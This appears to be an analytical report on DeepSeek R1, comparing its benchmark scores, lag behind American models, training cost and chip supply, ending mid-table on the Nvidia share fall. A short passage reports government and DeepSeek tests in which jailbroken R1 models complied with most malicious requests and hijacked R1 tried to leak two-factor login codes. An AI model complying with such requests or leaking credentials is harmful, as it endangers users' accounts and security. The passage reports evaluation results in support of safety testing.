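R1 and o1 each won five benchmarks. R1's largest lead was 2.5 points, while o1 led by more than eight points on Aider-Polyglot and by 17 on SimpleQA. The AIME result is effectively a tie, since the 2024 competition had 30 questions and a 0.6-point lead is about a fifth of a question. Guo and colleagues copied o1's scores from official reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China, and a different test set-up can easily move a score by a point or two.

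R1's lag varied by subject, as two older American models in the same comparison show. On SWE-bench Verified, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, scored 50.8, slightly more than R1. On SimpleQA, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 38.2, also more than R1. So R1 was level with the frontier in mathematics and perhaps three months behind in software engineering. It was more than eight months behind in its knowledge of obscure facts, since reasoning at length can't do much to recover a fact that a model never stored.

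R1's mathematics scores are less reliable because it might have seen the 2024 AIME questions during training. The exam took place before July 2024, the cutoff for the text used to train V3's base model. Guo and colleagues deleted any text that shared a run of ten words with a test question, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. They concede that this filter could have missed reworded questions.

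On the 2025 competition, which appeared after R1's training, R1 solved 11.3 of 15 questions on average and o1 solved 12.0. R1's success rate had dropped from 80% in 2024 to 75%, while o1's hardly changed, which is weak evidence that R1 had benefited from familiarity with the 2024 questions. But R1 was still within one question of o1, and V3 solved only 3.3, so R1 had clearly learned to do the mathematics.

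On 24 January 2025, four days after its release, R1 also tied for first place with o1 and an experimental Google model in Chatbot Arena's public voting, after an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. It had received few votes by then.

### What the US government measured

The most detailed official test came eight months later from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, CAISI ran seven models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built privately with universities and federal agencies. Thirteen benchmarks measured performance, and the rest covered topics such as security and censorship.

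Three of the models were DeepSeek's: R1, an improved version from May 2025 called R1-0528, and V3.1, from August. The other four were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. NIST gives these scores, as percentages of tasks solved:

| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
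| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |

R1 comes last on almost every line of CAISI's results, but it was the oldest model tested. Claude Opus 4 came out four months after R1, and GPT-5 more than six months after. CAISI didn't test o1, so these results don't show whether R1 had matched o1.

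CAISI's results allow a check on the scores that DeepSeek reported. In science, CAISI got 72.6 for R1 and DeepSeek had reported 71.5, so CAISI was evidently running the model properly. In software engineering, CAISI got 25.4, about half of DeepSeek's 49.2, most likely because the two used different methods. Guo and colleagues used a framework called Agentless, which leads a model through a fixed series of steps. According to NIST, CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 instead had models work as agents, which choose their own steps and use tools. If CAISI did the same in 2025, R1 was bound to score lower, because by DeepSeek's account it couldn't use tools.

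Software engineering is the weakest part of the claim that R1 equalled o1, although o1 might also have lost points under CAISI's method. DeepSeek had predicted that its next version would do better at software engineering, and R1-0528 scored 19 points higher only four months later.

V3.1 and GPT-5 came out two weeks apart, so they make a fairer comparison between the two countries. GPT-5 led by less than a point in general knowledge and by 33 points on the hacking exercises. V3.1 beat Claude Opus 4 in science and on both mathematics tests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department had carried out the evaluation under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which gave him a reason to announce a victory. He summarized the results as "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", which is fair for the hacking exercises but badly exaggerated for science.

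NIST also said that DeepSeek trailed in cost, security and adoption. One of the American models cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar work. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, so any lag in adoption had been shrinking fast.

R1 trailed the American models most widely on security. When CAISI used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that when attackers tried to hijack R1, it attempted to leak two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models.

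DeepSeek's own tests had similar results. Guo and colleagues found that R1 gave unsafe answers to 86% of such attacks, compared with 12% for o1. With DeepSeek's external filter switched on, R1's rate fell to 4%, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out. These results should matter a lot to a bank choosing a model, but they are little evidence of how long China takes to reach a given level of capability. A lag in safeguards may reflect priorities more than ability.

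### Three lags from one set of scores

On Epoch AI's index, the ECI, the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI published one set of scores around the end of 2025 and another in September 2026. The ranges in brackets show the uncertainty.

| Model | Released | Score, end of 2025 | Score, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.3 (130.1–138.5) | 135.8 (132.2–139.3) |
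| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.4 (131.1–138.0) | 136.6 (133.0–138.0) |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 142.3 (140.0–143.9) | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | 136.5 (132.4–138.3) | 133.1 (128.6–135.6) |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.3 (136.9–141.2) | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 141.8 (139.0–143.8) | 142.0 (140.0–143.4) |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.3 (141.9–148.4) | 144.8 (142.7–147.6) |

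R1 falls almost exactly halfway between o1 and o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released alongside o1-preview. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the newer scores make it about 98% likely that o1 was better than R1 and about 95% likely that R1 was better than o1-mini. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek also found that R1 beat o1-mini on 19 of the 20 tests on which they compared the two.

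To get a lag from these scores, one could ask how long it had been since an American model first passed R1's level. That model was o1:

5 December to 20 January = 46 days, or 1.5 months

Or one could ask how old the newest frontier model was that R1 had beaten. That was o1-mini:

12 September to 20 January = 130 days, or 4.3 months

Or one could ask how long o1 stayed ahead of every Chinese model. Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking passed it clearly in July 2025:

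5 December to 25 July = 232 days, or 7.6 months

Even these figures depend on small choices. Qwen3-Coder, which Alibaba published three days before Qwen3 Thinking, was already slightly ahead of o1 in the older scores. If a score within one point counts as a match, R1-0528 caught up with o1 in May, after 5.7 months.

The 1.5-month estimate is probably too short for R1, and the 4.3-month estimate too long. The American frontier went from o1-mini's level to o1's in a single jump, so public model releases don't show when it reached R1's level. If progress had been steady in between, it would have reached that level around 24 October 2024, 2.9 months before R1's release. Three months is therefore a reasonable single estimate of R1's lag.

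Epoch AI says it measures the lag from the last day when the leading American model was no better than the Chinese one. That rule would give R1 a lag of 1.5 months, yet Epoch AI's published minimum for the whole period is four months. Its published maximum of 14 months doesn't fit the rule either. That figure is GPT-4's age when, as Epoch AI explains, DeepSeek-V2 effectively caught up with it, scoring 125 against 126. American models hardly improved on GPT-4 until early 2024, so the rule would have given DeepSeek-V2 a lag of only two or three months.

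The published maximum is therefore the time that a Chinese developer took to match a particular American model. This is a good definition of a lag, and the one most people have in mind, but the six-week lag for R1 comes from a different definition. It is unclear which pair of models produced the four-month minimum, though R1 and o1-mini would fit.

### What R1 added to V3

DeepSeek released the original V3 on 26 December 2024, a month before Nvidia's shares fell. Epoch AI's newer scores put it at 133.1, more than three points below o1-mini. The older scores showed V3 level with o1-mini because Epoch AI had given one score to both the original and a better version that DeepSeek released in March 2025, which now scores 137.1.

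V3 was still a strong model, scoring three points above the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only about one point below the October version. This partly supports the complaint that Dario Amodei's essay had blurred the two versions. If V3 had nearly caught a model released two months earlier, seven to ten months was a rather long estimate of its lag, even allowing for the time Anthropic held its models before release.

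The separate scores also show how much difference R1 made. The figures below are for 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, first without R1 and then with it.

| Way of counting | V3 as China's best model | R1 as China's best model |
|---|---|---|
| Time since an American model first passed its level | 4.3 months | 1.5 months |
| Age of the newest frontier American model it had beaten | 7.0 months | 4.3 months |

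By either measure, R1 cut the lag by 12 weeks, a big step for one release. It came out 25 days after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher. The best reasoning models, improving at 14 points a year, take more than five months to gain that much, so even people who had studied V3 closely had good reason to be impressed by R1.

But someone measuring the lag carefully on 19 January would already have put it at four to seven months. An estimate that fell from years to months because of R1 must already have been out of date.

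### The years that had already gone

China's lag shortened mostly in 2024. That spring, Eric Schmidt and Joe Tsai put it at two years or more, which was already too long. The lag peaked at 14 months, until DeepSeek-V2 reduced it on 7 May.

The lag comes out longer if it is measured in the weeks just before DeepSeek-V2's release. Of the Chinese models Epoch AI had scored, the best at that point was 01.AI's Yi-34B, at 117. That was about level with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the kind of model behind the original ChatGPT of November 2022. Counting from ChatGPT's launch to the day before DeepSeek-V2's release gives a lag of 17 months, which is the longest these scores support and still well short of two years.

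By November 2024, when Schmidt changed his mind, the highest-scoring Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5, released in September. It scored 129.3, about seven points below o1-mini, and in the newer scores that gap is well outside the uncertainty ranges. But Qwen2.5 was within a point of the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest score of any model until o1-mini came out. On 18 November, when Schmidt spoke at Harvard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was five months old, and an American model had been clearly better than Qwen2.5 for only a little over two months.

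Schmidt was about right when he said that Chinese models were as powerful as American ones, if he meant GPT-4o. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o that same week, and it scored 129.8, almost the same as Qwen2.5. He was too generous to the Chinese models if he meant o1-preview or o1-mini, which had the reasoning training that Qwen2.5 lacked. He was correct that a two-year lead had gone, and the evidence was public before DeepSeek had shown anyone a reasoning model.

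These figures for 2024 are less precise than they look, because the older scores give V3 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro one score each, even though versions of each model were released months apart. Gemini 1.5 Pro's older score is 132.3, while the newer scores put its May version at 127.2 and its September version at 132.7. Giving the May version the later version's score makes the American lead in mid-2024 look longer than it was, while doing the same for V3 makes the lead that winter look shorter. The published average lag of seven months could therefore be too high or too low, though hardly by enough for the true lag to be years.

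### Do benchmarks flatter a follower?

A company that is catching up knows which tests the leaders report and can train for those tests. Its training data may also include the test questions, or discussions of them, from the web. The leaders, meanwhile, may have worked on abilities that nobody has yet built a good test for. If so, R1's scores would overstate how close it was to the American frontier.

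R1 did best at mathematics and competitive programming, two of the main subjects of its reinforcement learning. It did worse on obscure facts, and much worse at software work when CAISI tested it.

Epoch AI's index may share the bias. Its older scores put V3.1 at 138.5, three points below R1-0528 and slightly below the original R1. In CAISI's tests, V3.1 was DeepSeek's best model, mainly because of its results on software and security tasks. V3.1's index score is uncertain enough that its lower ranking could be due to chance, but R1 would probably have scored lower on an index that gave those tasks more weight.

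However, R1 still did well on questions it can't have seen. It came within one question of o1 on the 2025 AIME and scored about as well as o1 on Humanity's Last Exam, although the way that exam's makers chose its questions favoured R1.

If benchmark bias raised R1's score by five points and left o1-mini's unchanged, R1's true score would be about 134.7, below o1-mini's, and most of its gain over V3 would disappear. R1 would then be a much less important model, and the lag on 20 January 2025 would return to what it had been with V3, 4.3 months on one count and seven on the other.

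### Models that only their makers could use

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1, but the public couldn't use it until 16 April 2025. It scores 147.1, more than seven points above R1. OpenAI had therefore already demonstrated a much better model by the time people were calling R1 level with the American frontier.

OpenAI's o3 doesn't change the 1.5-month figure, because o1 had already passed R1's level. The figure depends instead on when OpenAI first had o1 internally. OpenAI published results from an unfinished version of o1 in September 2024. If that version was already better than R1, which isn't certain, the American lead was at least 4.3 months rather than 1.5.

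o3 does matter for measuring how long China would need to reach what American companies already had. In Epoch AI's newer scores, the first Chinese model to pass o3 was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, on 27 January 2026, 9.4 months after o3's release and 13.2 months after its announcement. Ruth Porat's "year-plus", which looked too long beside R1's scores, is much easier to defend if she was thinking of models like o3. The 13.2-month figure is a little unfair to China, however, because o3's score is for the version OpenAI released in April, and OpenAI could have improved the model in the four months after announcing it.

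Chinese companies have unreleased models too. DeepSeek let people try R1-Lite-Preview two months before it published R1, and nobody outside the company knows how good its best internal model was by then. A fair comparison would need dates for private models on both sides, which neither side publishes regularly. Even so, accounting for unreleased models probably lengthens the American lead, since DeepSeek seems to have held its models back for less time than OpenAI and Anthropic did.

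Unreleased models hardly matter to someone choosing a model to use, since only released ones are available. They matter more to a government worried about what a rival could build in secret, or to a company using its best model to develop the next one. Even then, adding the four months between o3's announcement and its release to the longest lag Epoch AI has measured gives 18 months, still less than two years.

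## What R1's training cost did and did not show

R1's scores were only part of the surprise in January 2025. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek's low prices and efficiency had caused the frenzy that month, and that the main headline was a training cost of $6 million. That figure was for V3, an earlier model. DeepSeek had reported in December that training V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Willison pointed out that Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model, had taken 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many.

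### What the $5.576 million covered

The figure is the cost of one successful training run. DeepSeek's own report excluded earlier research and trial runs, and the figure also leaves out salaries, data collection and chip purchases. Patel and colleagues said that quoting it as the full cost was like mistaking the price of one part for the price of the whole product. They said that one innovation in V3 took a team several months to develop.

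Even the $2 an hour is notional, because DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a range of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for this kind of chip, which would put the cost of V3's chip-hours between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

The figure also excludes the work of turning V3 into R1. DeepSeek published that cost in September 2025, in supplementary material to the version of its paper in the journal *Nature*, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. With the breakdown from *DeepSeek-R1*, the whole bill for chip time looks like this:

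| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, final run | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero, the experimental model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

In January, people quoted V3's training cost as if it were R1's. In September, some headlines left out V3's cost, among them CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. That sum covers only the further training that turned V3 into R1, and is a twentieth of the two models' combined training cost.

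Denain and Wu offer a way to guess at the rest. They compared three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the part that went to final runs of released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI) and 22.6% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, its $5.87 million of final runs implies total computing spending of between $26 million and $61 million. The estimate is rough, since DeepSeek released other models in the same year and may have worked differently from these companies. It also omits salaries, but it is still a better estimate of R1's development cost than $6 million.

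### Checking the figure

Some people thought DeepSeek had lied about the cost. Outsiders can check, because the number of operations needed to train a model of this type is roughly six for every parameter in use and every token of text. Two of the six process the token, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameter. For V3 that gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

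Epoch AI's database of models has almost the same figure, 3.4 × 10^24. The next step is to ask how many operations the chips could have carried out in the time that DeepSeek reported. The main part of the run took 2.66 million hours, and an H800 can do at most about 1.5 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second:

2.66 million × 3,600 seconds × 1.5 × 10^15 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 operations

DeepSeek would therefore have used about 23% of its chips' computing capacity, which is within the 15% to 35% range that Denain and Wu assume for training on H800s. If DeepSeek had left most of its chip hours out of the report, this percentage would look impossibly high. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* arrives at the same percentage and finds no evidence of under-reporting. Its author was instead puzzled that the run had been so expensive.

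The cost estimate relies on DeepSeek's reported number of training tokens. Amodei pointed out that nobody outside the company can verify that number, though anyone can count the parameters in the published weights. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens, the run would have cost about $11 million, which would hardly change the argument.

V3's quality also made people suspicious. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing to train as V3 but did much worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributed the difference to V3's better design and perhaps better data. Patel and colleagues suspected that some of the data came from OpenAI's models. If so, V3's quality depended partly on OpenAI's spending, which a count of DeepSeek's chip hours would not include.

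DeepSeek's January paper didn't give R1's own share of the cost, and Patel and colleagues thought the company had withheld it because disclosing it would reveal that DeepSeek had more chips than it admitted. Before the disclosure, Epoch AI guessed about $1 million. Its estimate assumed that the model wrote 65,536 answers at each training step, which the author called the biggest uncertainty. The true number was 512. R1-Zero's training involved about a hundred times fewer answers than Epoch AI had assumed, but still cost about a fifth of its estimate.

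The chips must have been far less busy than in V3's training. They would have run at about 1% of capacity if the answers were as long as Epoch AI assumed, and perhaps 2% or 3% if they were longer. That is low but believable, because writing answers one token at a time leaves much of each chip idle. Denain and Wu assume between 1% and 10% in their detailed calculations for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's reported hours were therefore more than enough for the work it described, and the $294,000 doesn't look like an understatement.

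### Where the savings came from

Epoch AI estimates that V3 used much less training compute, the total number of operations, than the American models people compared it with. Its two estimates for closed models are speculative, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its model's training compute.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Multiple of V3 |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1 |
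| R1, including V3 | 4 × 10^24 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (speculative) | 2.7 × 10^25 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11 |
| o1 (speculative) | 4 × 10^25 | 12 |

Almost all of the difference between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B comes from one design choice. Both models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion, about one-eleventh as many.

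V3 needs so few because it is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and each token is processed by eight of them plus one that is always used. V3 can therefore store as much as a large model while doing only the arithmetic of a much smaller one.

The saving brings an engineering problem, because the experts sit on different chips and the model has to send each token's data from chip to chip and back at every layer. Epoch AI estimated that if all of this traffic went over the network between machines, just one of the several transfers would take more than 11 days, and all of them together could take longer than the 55-day run. The H800's slow connections made this worse. DeepSeek's engineers had the chips calculate while data was moving. They also steered tokens towards experts in the same machine, where even an H800's connections were about four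 times faster than the network.

DeepSeek also cut training costs by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. These are less precise than the usual 16-bit numbers, but the chips can process them up to twice as fast. DeepSeek trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead as well, so the model learned more from the same text. A fourth technique, multi-head latent attention, shrinks the key-value cache by about 93%, according to Patel and colleagues. It mostly makes a finished model cheaper to run, but it would have helped with R1's training too, because reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers.

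Little of this was new in January 2025. DeepSeek had introduced latent attention with V2 the previous May, and Patel and colleagues noted that leading American laboratories had been training with 8-bit numbers for some time. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* cites engineers who said that people in high-performance computing had always done this kind of optimization. The article also describes V3 as extremely good for the computing it used.

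Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek's software was still about six months behind that of OpenAI and Anthropic in efficiency. The comparison with Llama may have misled people, because Meta published its costs and the more efficient American companies did not.

R1's price added to the confusion about its training cost. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. Epoch AI thought most of the difference was OpenAI's profit margin. Patel and colleagues believed DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers, and pointed out that Google's reasoning model was even cheaper. Prices set this way are very weak evidence of what either company paid to train its model.

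### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Amodei's essay contains the best-known argument that V3's cost was nothing out of the ordinary. It has three premises:

1. The cost of training a model to a given level falls about fourfold a year.
2. The American models that people compared with V3 were about a year old.
3. V3 was about twofold weaker, meaning that an American company could have matched it for half of what it had spent on its own model.

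Given the factors of four and two, V3 would have been on trend if it cost an eighth as much as those models. Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost between 3.6 and nine times as much as V3. Epoch AI's compute estimates give a ratio of eight, though its estimate for Sonnet may rest on Amodei's remark. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was on trend at best, and "probably not even that".

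The second premise doesn't fit Amodei's own dates. He put V3's training seven to ten months after Sonnet's, the same range he used for the lag. At fourfold a year, costs fall by a factor of 2.2 in seven months and 3.2 in ten. With his other factor of two, he should have expected a saving of between 4.5 and 6.3 times. The true interval may be near the shorter end. Willison noted in a comment on the essay that Sonnet's stated training cutoff is April 2024, at the very end of the period in which Anthropic supposedly trained it.

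Amodei called the fourfold figure in the first premise a guess. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms and a 1.3-fold gain from cheaper hardware, which multiply to 3.9. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which may well be the study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites for a range of two- to sixfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds a threefold gain, but in the cost of running models, which can fall for different reasons. The agreement around three or four therefore rests on less evidence than it seems to.

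*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind Epoch AI's capability index, takes another route. It compares models of different sizes that Meta trained in the same way, to see how much capability extra computing buys. It attributes the rest of the frontier's progress to better methods. Better methods added 0.297 units of capability a year, and multiplying the computing by e (about 2.7) added 0.168, so the computing needed for a fixed level fell each year by a factor of:

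e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The paper's range is from one to 50, depending mostly on which family of Meta's models is used for the second number. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an equally cautious estimate of the yearly fall, a factor of several and possibly ten or more, and suggests that better data may explain most of it.

Others think the usual estimates are too high. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to the adoption of the transformer, the design nearly all language models now use, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes help more as models grow, so part of what looks like steady invention may come from companies building bigger models.

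*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes Amodei's figure of a fourfold efficiency gain each year. Over seven years that would compound to a gain of about 16,000-fold, which the writer finds unbelievable and which could come from counting some improvements both as efficiency and as extra computing. The writer admits to having no experience of training language models, but the post includes a useful check. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and seven years later a programmer matched it on one set of tests for $73. The cost therefore fell about 2.5-fold a year from all causes combined.

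Much of this dispute is about why costs fall. Amodei's argument depends only on the total savings, whether they come from algorithms, data or chips.

V3 was also catching up to existing models, and costs may fall faster for developers in that position. The forum post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which the AI safety organization MIRI republished in summary, estimates how fast the cost of matching an existing capability level falls. Its median estimate is 16-fold a year, and its author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold. One commenter thought such rates were reasonable, if slightly high, for the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but too high as a measure of progress in algorithms.

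The third premise is the weakest, because V3 doesn't look twofold weaker than Sonnet on a broad range of tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* implies that halving a model's computing sets it back by about a fifth of a year's progress, or roughly three points on the ECI at the recent pace. V3 should then have scored about three points below Sonnet, but its score fell between those of Sonnet's June and October versions. DeepSeek's own tests do support Amodei's view that Sonnet was better at real programming. V3 fixed 42% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, while the October Sonnet fixed 50.8%.

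The table gives the saving to expect after seven to ten months at four of these rates, with and without Amodei's third premise.

| Yearly fall in cost or computing | If V3 was as good as Sonnet | If V3 was twofold weaker |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (the GPT-2 comparison) | 1.7 to 2.1 | 3.4 to 4.3 |
| Fourfold (Amodei) | 2.2 to 3.2 | 4.5 to 6.3 |
| Sixfold (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 2.8 to 4.5 | 5.7 to 8.9 |
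| 16-fold (the catch-up estimate from MIRI) | 5.0 to 10.1 | 10.1 to 20.2 |

Whether V3 was ahead of Amodei's trend depends on what Sonnet cost, and Amodei declined to give the exact number. If the saving was eightfold, V3 was somewhat ahead of the trend even with his third premise, and well ahead without it. If Sonnet cost only $20 million, the saving was 3.6-fold and V3 was close to the trend or behind it.

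V3 was probably better than the trend he described, and about normal for a company catching up. The possible error is a factor of two or three. The popular claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost American companies billions implies a factor of several hundred, because it compares the cost of one training run with other companies' total spending.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

About 10,000 of the 50,000 Hopper chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate were H100s, which Alexandr Wang thought made up the whole stock. Another 10,000 or so were H800s, and the remaining 30,000 were presumably H20s, with many more on order. Patel and colleagues were confident that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in chips, and they estimated that all its servers cost $1.6 billion. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created and financed it, and High-Flyer used some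 of them for trading. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 of the older A100s in 2021, before any export restrictions.

If this is right, no more than about a fifth of the Hopper chips were a kind Nvidia was never allowed to sell to China. Even those may not all have been smuggled. Patel and colleagues wrote of "access" and said the chips were in several places, and a Chinese company could legally rent H100s in a foreign data centre.

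DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and R1 on 512. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia confirmed it had delivered the H800s before the restrictions took effect, and that US officials had earlier suspected DeepSeek of holding unauthorized H100s. In job advertisements that Patel and colleagues cite, DeepSeek boasted of access to tens of thousands of chips, so it wanted applicants to believe it had far more than 2,048.

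Available estimates suggest that DeepSeek did not need any banned chips, including the hidden H100s that Wang had used to explain how it kept up. The final training runs for V3 and R1 took 2.9 million chip hours. If final runs were between 9.6% and 22.6% of DeepSeek's research computing, as at the companies that Denain and Wu studied, the total was between 13 million and 31 million chip hours. That is the work of 1,500 to 3,500 chips running continuously for a year. The 10,000 H800s in SemiAnalysis's estimate, which were legal when Nvidia sold them, could have done nearly three times the higher amount in that time.

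The same arithmetic raises doubt about the larger estimate. Fifty thousand chips would provide 438 million chip-hours in a year, of which V3 and R1 used 0.7%, an oddly small share compared with those of the other companies. DeepSeek may have received many of the H20s late in the year or used them to answer customers' questions, for which they are well suited, and High-Flyer had its own needs. The estimate may instead be too high. It comes from one firm's own model of the chip market.

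This evidence does not settle whether DeepSeek had 10,000 H100s or none, but the answer would matter more for judging enforcement of the export controls than for explaining R1.

### From cost to lag

Many people, investors among them, took V3's low cost as a sign that chips mattered less than they had thought. If a shortage of chips was all that kept China behind, the lag should then shrink. How much it should shrink depends on how a shortage of computing turns into a delay, and a simple model gives some idea. Suppose the leader and the follower both increase their computing at the same rate, and both learn every new trick at the same time. A follower with a fixed fraction of the leader's computing then reaches each level late by:

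lag in years = ln(leader's computing ÷ follower's computing) ÷ ln(yearly growth in computing × yearly gain in efficiency)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in computing for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. With a threefold gain in efficiency, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing would lag by:

ln(10) ÷ ln(5 × 3) ≈ 0.85 years, or about 10 months

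At the low end of the report's range, a twofold gain, the lag is 12 months, and at the high end, a sixfold gain, it is eight months. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing can therefore be less than a year behind. With the threefold gain, it would be two years behind only if it had less than a two-hundredth of the leader's computing, so people who thought the export controls would keep China two or three years behind were expecting a lot from them.

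If DeepSeek had a secret method that made its training twice as efficient as anyone else's, the same formula implies that the lag would shrink by about three months for as long as the method stayed secret. But DeepSeek published its methods, and Patel and colleagues expected Western laboratories to copy them almost at once. Once both sides use a method, the ratio between them returns to what it was. And if companies spend their savings on better models, as Amodei argued, whoever has the most chips gains the most.

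The model leaves out the advantage of going second, which may be the main thing V3 and R1 revealed. A leader has to try many ideas to find one that works, and a follower can skip most of the failures. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore use a larger share of their computing for final training runs. MiniMax used 22.6%, compared with OpenAI's 9.6%, but Z.ai's share was 12.3%, close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to 12.2% when its video models are excluded. Denain and Wu called the evidence inconclusive because it covered only three companies and had wide margins of error.

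Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives clearer individual cases. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. They knew only the outline of its design and used perhaps half the computing power, though their version was less accurate. The article also repeats a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after o1 was announced. If the rumour is true, knowing that the method worked was most of what a strong laboratory needed, whether in America or in China.

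A follower can also train on the leader's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that this lets a company come close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less computing, and with far less for a narrow skill such as mathematics. It doubts that distillation fully makes up for a tenfold shortage of computing. Distillation and copying also work only on models that already exist, so they can shorten a lag but can't put a company in the lead by themselves.

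Low training costs can't remove the lag. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own. DeepSeek V3's main training run alone took 55 days. A company that relies on copying will therefore be at least a few months behind, however little it spends, unless it learns the ideas before the leader releases the model.

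If China was behind for other reasons, such as a late start on reasoning models, cheap training would not have changed the lag. The two- or threefold advantage in chips that Amodei thought the American companies had gives them a lead of only about four months in the simple model. On that view, V3's low cost was a sign of good engineering but gave little reason to expect China to catch up faster.

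Staying a few months behind the frontier also costs far more than $6 million. Over about a year up to 2025, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development, and Z.ai spent $216 million. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion in 2024, between 23 and 35 times as much. For a large company or a government, $200 million a year is a small expense, and several Chinese companies could afford it at once. One company's failure was therefore less likely to lengthen the lag to years.

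## The share-price fall and the political reaction

Investors alarmed by V3's low reported cost mostly sold shares in the companies that supply AI developers with chips and electricity. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on Monday 27 January 2025. Rai and Purnell reported that the company lost $589 billion of its value, a stock-market record. The pattern of losses that day suggests that investors were worried about something other than China catching up in AI, although people often cite the fall as proof that it had.

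### Who lost and who gained

Hansen and Alpert (2025), in *AI Stock Rout*, reported most of the changes below on the evening of the fall. The figures for Amazon, Alibaba and chipmakers as a group come from Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank.

| Share or index | Change | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
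| Vistra | −28% | Sells electricity |
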